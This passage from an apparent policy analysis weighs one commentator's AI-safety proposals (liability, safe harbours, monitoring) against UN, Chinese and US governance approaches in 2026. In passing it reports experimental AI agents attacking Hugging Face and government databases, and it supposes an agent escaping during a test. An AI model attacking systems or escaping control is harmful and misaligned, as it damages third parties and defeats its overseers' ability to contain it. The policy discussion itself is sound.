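Only weeks before Banifatemi asked for a strong mandate in New Delhi, he and Yee Amezaga recommended flexible rules that protect people "without slowing innovation". They also proposed a safe harbour to legally protect companies that disclose incidents early, instead of a "punitive response". Companies would probably prefer both ideas to a mandate.

The California case shows why a safe harbour might help. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80 or more incidents, according to Xinhua, and Bonta used the company's admission of the higher number against it in the complaint. Other companies may conclude they should record and admit less. But if a safe harbour were so broad that a firm could escape every penalty by reporting an accident promptly, the firm would again save $200,000 by skipping the test.

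The most workable combination is to punish companies for failing to test, monitor or report, but let them choose their methods. A company that had run the required tests and reported an accident promptly would get a lower fine but still owe compensation to anyone it hurt. Regulators could update the thresholds as they learned more, provided they published each change before enforcing it. Most of these ideas are in Banifatemi's talks and articles, but he has not combined them this way. He doesn't say how large the penalties should be or who should impose them.

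Cognizant could profit from such rules. Besides Neuro AI Trust, it has a TRUST Framework, which the January article promotes as a way to detect risks continuously. In *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2025*, Cognizant calls itself a strategic partner of the Forum and presents its responsible AI work as a service to clients. A legal duty to monitor AI would create demand for such products, and a safe harbour would help companies that deploy AI for others when something goes wrong.

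His call for penalties is harder to explain by commercial interest, because Cognizant might have to pay them. The claim that monitoring speeds up deployment deserves more suspicion, since it has no cited evidence and a seller of monitoring software would want customers to believe it.

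## How his views compare with UN, Chinese and US approaches

Banifatemi wants a strong mandate for AI safety, but he has not said who should write or enforce it. By late 2026 governments were taking three approaches. At the UN, every state can join the discussion of AI governance. China has founded its own organisation and offers developing countries models and training. The United States works with its leading AI companies and talks to China directly.

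None of Banifatemi's surviving talks or articles endorses any of the three.

### The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the terms for two new bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all 193 member states can compare policies, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Some commentators compare the panel to the UN's climate science panel.

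Narayanan and Danish argue for this route in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. They say AI governance is scattered across the G7, the G20, BRICS and a series of summits, with overlapping agendas and results that sometimes sideline developing countries' priorities. They believe the UN can bring this work together because it has a mandate from all its members. They also think the panel would let every country argue from the same evidence, including countries that can't afford to produce their own.

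The Dialogue is for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and the panel's role is to inform. Neither can give orders to companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for a $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries.

### China's WAICO and open models

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Sixth Tone reported that he wanted "a widely accepted global governance framework for AI at an early date". A year later, President Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), and 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed WAICO's founding agreement.

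Xi argued that no single country should dominate AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he called for "a symphony of global cooperation" and objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security to put their own safety above that of others. American restrictions have kept China from buying some of the most advanced technology, so he was also speaking about China's own position. He offered developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather warning system.

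He also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. When a company releases a model openly, anyone can download it and adapt it, for instance to a local language, without further permission. This appeals to governments that can't pay American prices, but they still need the hardware to run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 during the conference, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

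According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), WAICO aims to help Global South countries develop AI faster and build the capacity to govern it. It will be based in Shanghai, is open to all countries, and commits its members to equality and respect for sovereignty.

In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says she thinks countries priced out of the best US models, and tired of following rules made in institutions they didn't build, may well find a Shanghai alternative attractive. But she also sees WAICO as a way to get them to depend on Chinese technology, and she won't believe it has traction until a broader range of countries signs. The 29 signatories make up about 15% of the UN's membership.

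Open release may not last either. Schaefer points out that bigger models cost more to train, which tempts developers to sell access instead. Countries could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

### Washington's accord and its talks with Beijing

The US approach is based on the fact that a few companies build the most capable models. These companies know their systems best and can change a safeguard in days, while a law can take years. The EU's rules on high-risk AI, for example, have been delayed. The US administration also wants to preserve the American lead in AI, which it thinks regulation would endanger.

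On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting, and reports that some of the audits will be external. On that occasion the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) was more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating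 ambition*.

The accord includes audits, which Banifatemi would welcome, though he considers periodic audits too slow. It lacks the penalty he asked for in New Delhi. That could change, since Open Magazine also reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

The other half of US policy is direct talks with China, the only other country that produces many leading models. The two governments agreed in May to discuss AI, and at a September summit in Washington they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House text uses "SI" throughout and the Chinese text uses "AI". Less than a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

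Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still argued strongly for the talks on 10 November. He said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences, but could guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness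 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The clearest result came a day later, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This principle is worthwhile, but it doesn't help the loan applicants and patients in examples like Banifatemi's.

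### Whether a seat brings influence

At the New Delhi launch, Chou-Lambert of the UN said that about 30 countries took part in the AI summit in Seoul, over 60 in Paris and over 100 in New Delhi. The last figure may be slightly too high, because Narayanan and Danish give a similar number for countries and international organisations combined. The growth is large either way, but it is harder to say what the added countries changed.

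The documents did change. The New Delhi Declaration, which 92 countries had signed by March, lists sharing AI resources first among its seven themes. The companies' New Delhi commitments also cover the multilingual testing that the maternity service in Malawi needed. But India hosted the summit and set its themes, so a smaller meeting there might have produced much the same text. Delivery is also optional. Narayanan and Danish call the Declaration's language aspirational, and companies are to report on their promises through a voluntary scheme.

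The vote on the UN panel is better evidence that the number of countries on each side matters. The General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Each state had one vote, so small countries could have outvoted large ones on who would assess the science.

They have no such vote over computing power or money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into US AI in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026). Guterres's proposed fund equals about 1% of that. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, conclude that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". By capability they mean a country's ability to evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build its own data sets and get computing power.

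That conclusion suits the Chinese government, which offers training and models. It also fits the experience of Kenya, which has a seat in the international network of safety institutes but has not been documented running a model in the network's joint tests. Seats still matter, however, because somebody has to decide which capabilities to pay for. Philip Thigo made this point about power at the same event.

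Banifatemi's call for shared ownership of testing tools puts him closer to Cai and Guan. His doubt that training alone would be enough also applies to China's offer of 5,000 places over five years, which would come to fewer than 40 per country if spread evenly across about 130 developing countries. However, he asked for seats on companies' safety teams, and has left open whether developing countries should also have votes in international bodies and what those votes should cover.

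### Overlapping networks

At the launch of a new AI safety network in New Delhi, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras complained about networks that overlap and compete.

His complaint is stronger for small countries than for large ones. The first UN Dialogue took place in Geneva days before WAIC opened in Shanghai, so a ministry with two AI specialists would have had to split them up or skip a meeting. The organisers of rival bodies also have reasons to want separate ones. Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, where Banifatemi has co-chaired a working group. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains whose signatories include India and the Philippines.

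Competition can help the countries the rivals are courting. A government with offers from both Washington and Shanghai can ask each for better terms, or accept parts of both. In APP's *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association said that countries unable to build a regulatory framework from scratch can adopt ready-made solutions that suit them. The Chinese hosts also present WAICO as compatible with the UN. The chair's statement supports both the Dialogue and the scientific panel, and Guterres attended the opening.

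The greater danger is that rival bodies will refuse each other's test results. A developer would then have to repeat the same safety test for each bloc, and some would skip the smaller markets. The shared testing protocols that Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want would help prevent this. The chair's statement from Shanghai also calls for countries to recognise each other's standards, and Cai and Guan recommend that regions do the same for testing tools.

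There is already one encouraging case, despite the rivalry between governments. In March 2026 the Chinese company Huawei obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Cognizant also follows. The auditor was Swiss, and the certificate covers nearly 100 sites worldwide, according to APP.

Incident reports are a harder case. If a clinic in Malawi reported a missed emergency to one network and a clinic in India reported a similar one to another, both networks might miss the pattern. Banifatemi wants national observatories to combine such reports, but he has not said which international body, if any, should connect them. He also does not seem worried about adding to the number of bodies, since he has helped to start several.

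### How much the Global South has in common

Cai and Guan divide the countries of the Global South into four types. They score each country's capacity, from data centres to regulators, and then use its AI strategy, draft laws, budget and foreign partnerships to judge its aims.

| Type | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Use AI for development | Most African Union members |
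| Rule-balancing | Adopt outside rules on safety and compliance | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Control their own technology and rules | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Work through regional and global bodies | Pacific and Caribbean island states |

They therefore doubt that the Global South will soon become a "third pole" beside the United States and China. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. By their count, Africa has about 260 data centres, against more than 4,400 in the United States, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia can afford to build their own.

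The classification is rough. It puts most of Africa under one heading, although Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes and Malawi does not. Cai and Guan also assume that capability explains a country's choices better than ideology does, so their four types can't prove it. Their main prediction is still plausible. India wants to sell AI as well as buy it, and may be less keen than Malawi on strict liability for developers. Both countries would gain from better tests in their own languages.

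Banifatemi's claim about weak institutions generalizes across most of the Global South, but his remark that "rhythms are not exportable" allows for the differences that Cai and Guan describe. The network's projects, such as multilingual benchmarks, are the kind of narrow joint work that Cai and Guan expect to succeed. Banifatemi has not said what should happen when the interests of two developing countries conflict.

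### Does inclusion slow action on frontier risks?

People most worried about frontier AI, the most capable models, could object that all this takes too long. Almost a year passed between the General Assembly's resolution and the first Dialogue, and OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as that meeting. The few companies that build such systems can shut them down, and a few governments can force them to. On this view, waiting for 193 states to agree would delay action while adding very little control.

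The objection is convincing for emergencies. If an AI agent escapes during a test in California, calling the right laboratory will help more than holding a debate in Geneva.

But small groups are not always quick. After agreeing to hold talks, the United States and China took four months to agree on an incident channel. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings, but as of mid-November, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

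Small groups also leave out people who could get hurt. A country outside the US-China channel has no assurance that anyone would warn it if its government databases came under attack, as California alleges happened in the OpenAI case. Open release widens the problem because anyone with enough hardware, in any country, can run a model like Kimi K3, whatever the US and China agree about their own laboratories.

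A meeting with delegations from dozens of countries can also put frontier risks on its agenda, as the one in Shanghai did. In a statement from the meeting, the chair warned of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asked leading companies to add guardrails to their models. The statement sets no deadline or penalty, so it is weak as regulation. Xi's speech contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who adds that it isn't clear he means what AI safety researchers mean.

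Governments and companies that can stop a dangerous system should act at once, and that power should come with a duty to warn everyone else. Bodies with wider membership can then work on tests and standards, where a few months' delay does less damage than leaving out the people who know how a system fails.

Banifatemi's preference for flexible rules fits this fairly well, as does his concern about slow correction in poorer countries. A warning system for two capitals would not speed up that correction. But his case for the Global South is about products in everyday use. He has not said whether a small group should act first when a frontier model is the danger, or what that group would then owe the countries outside it.
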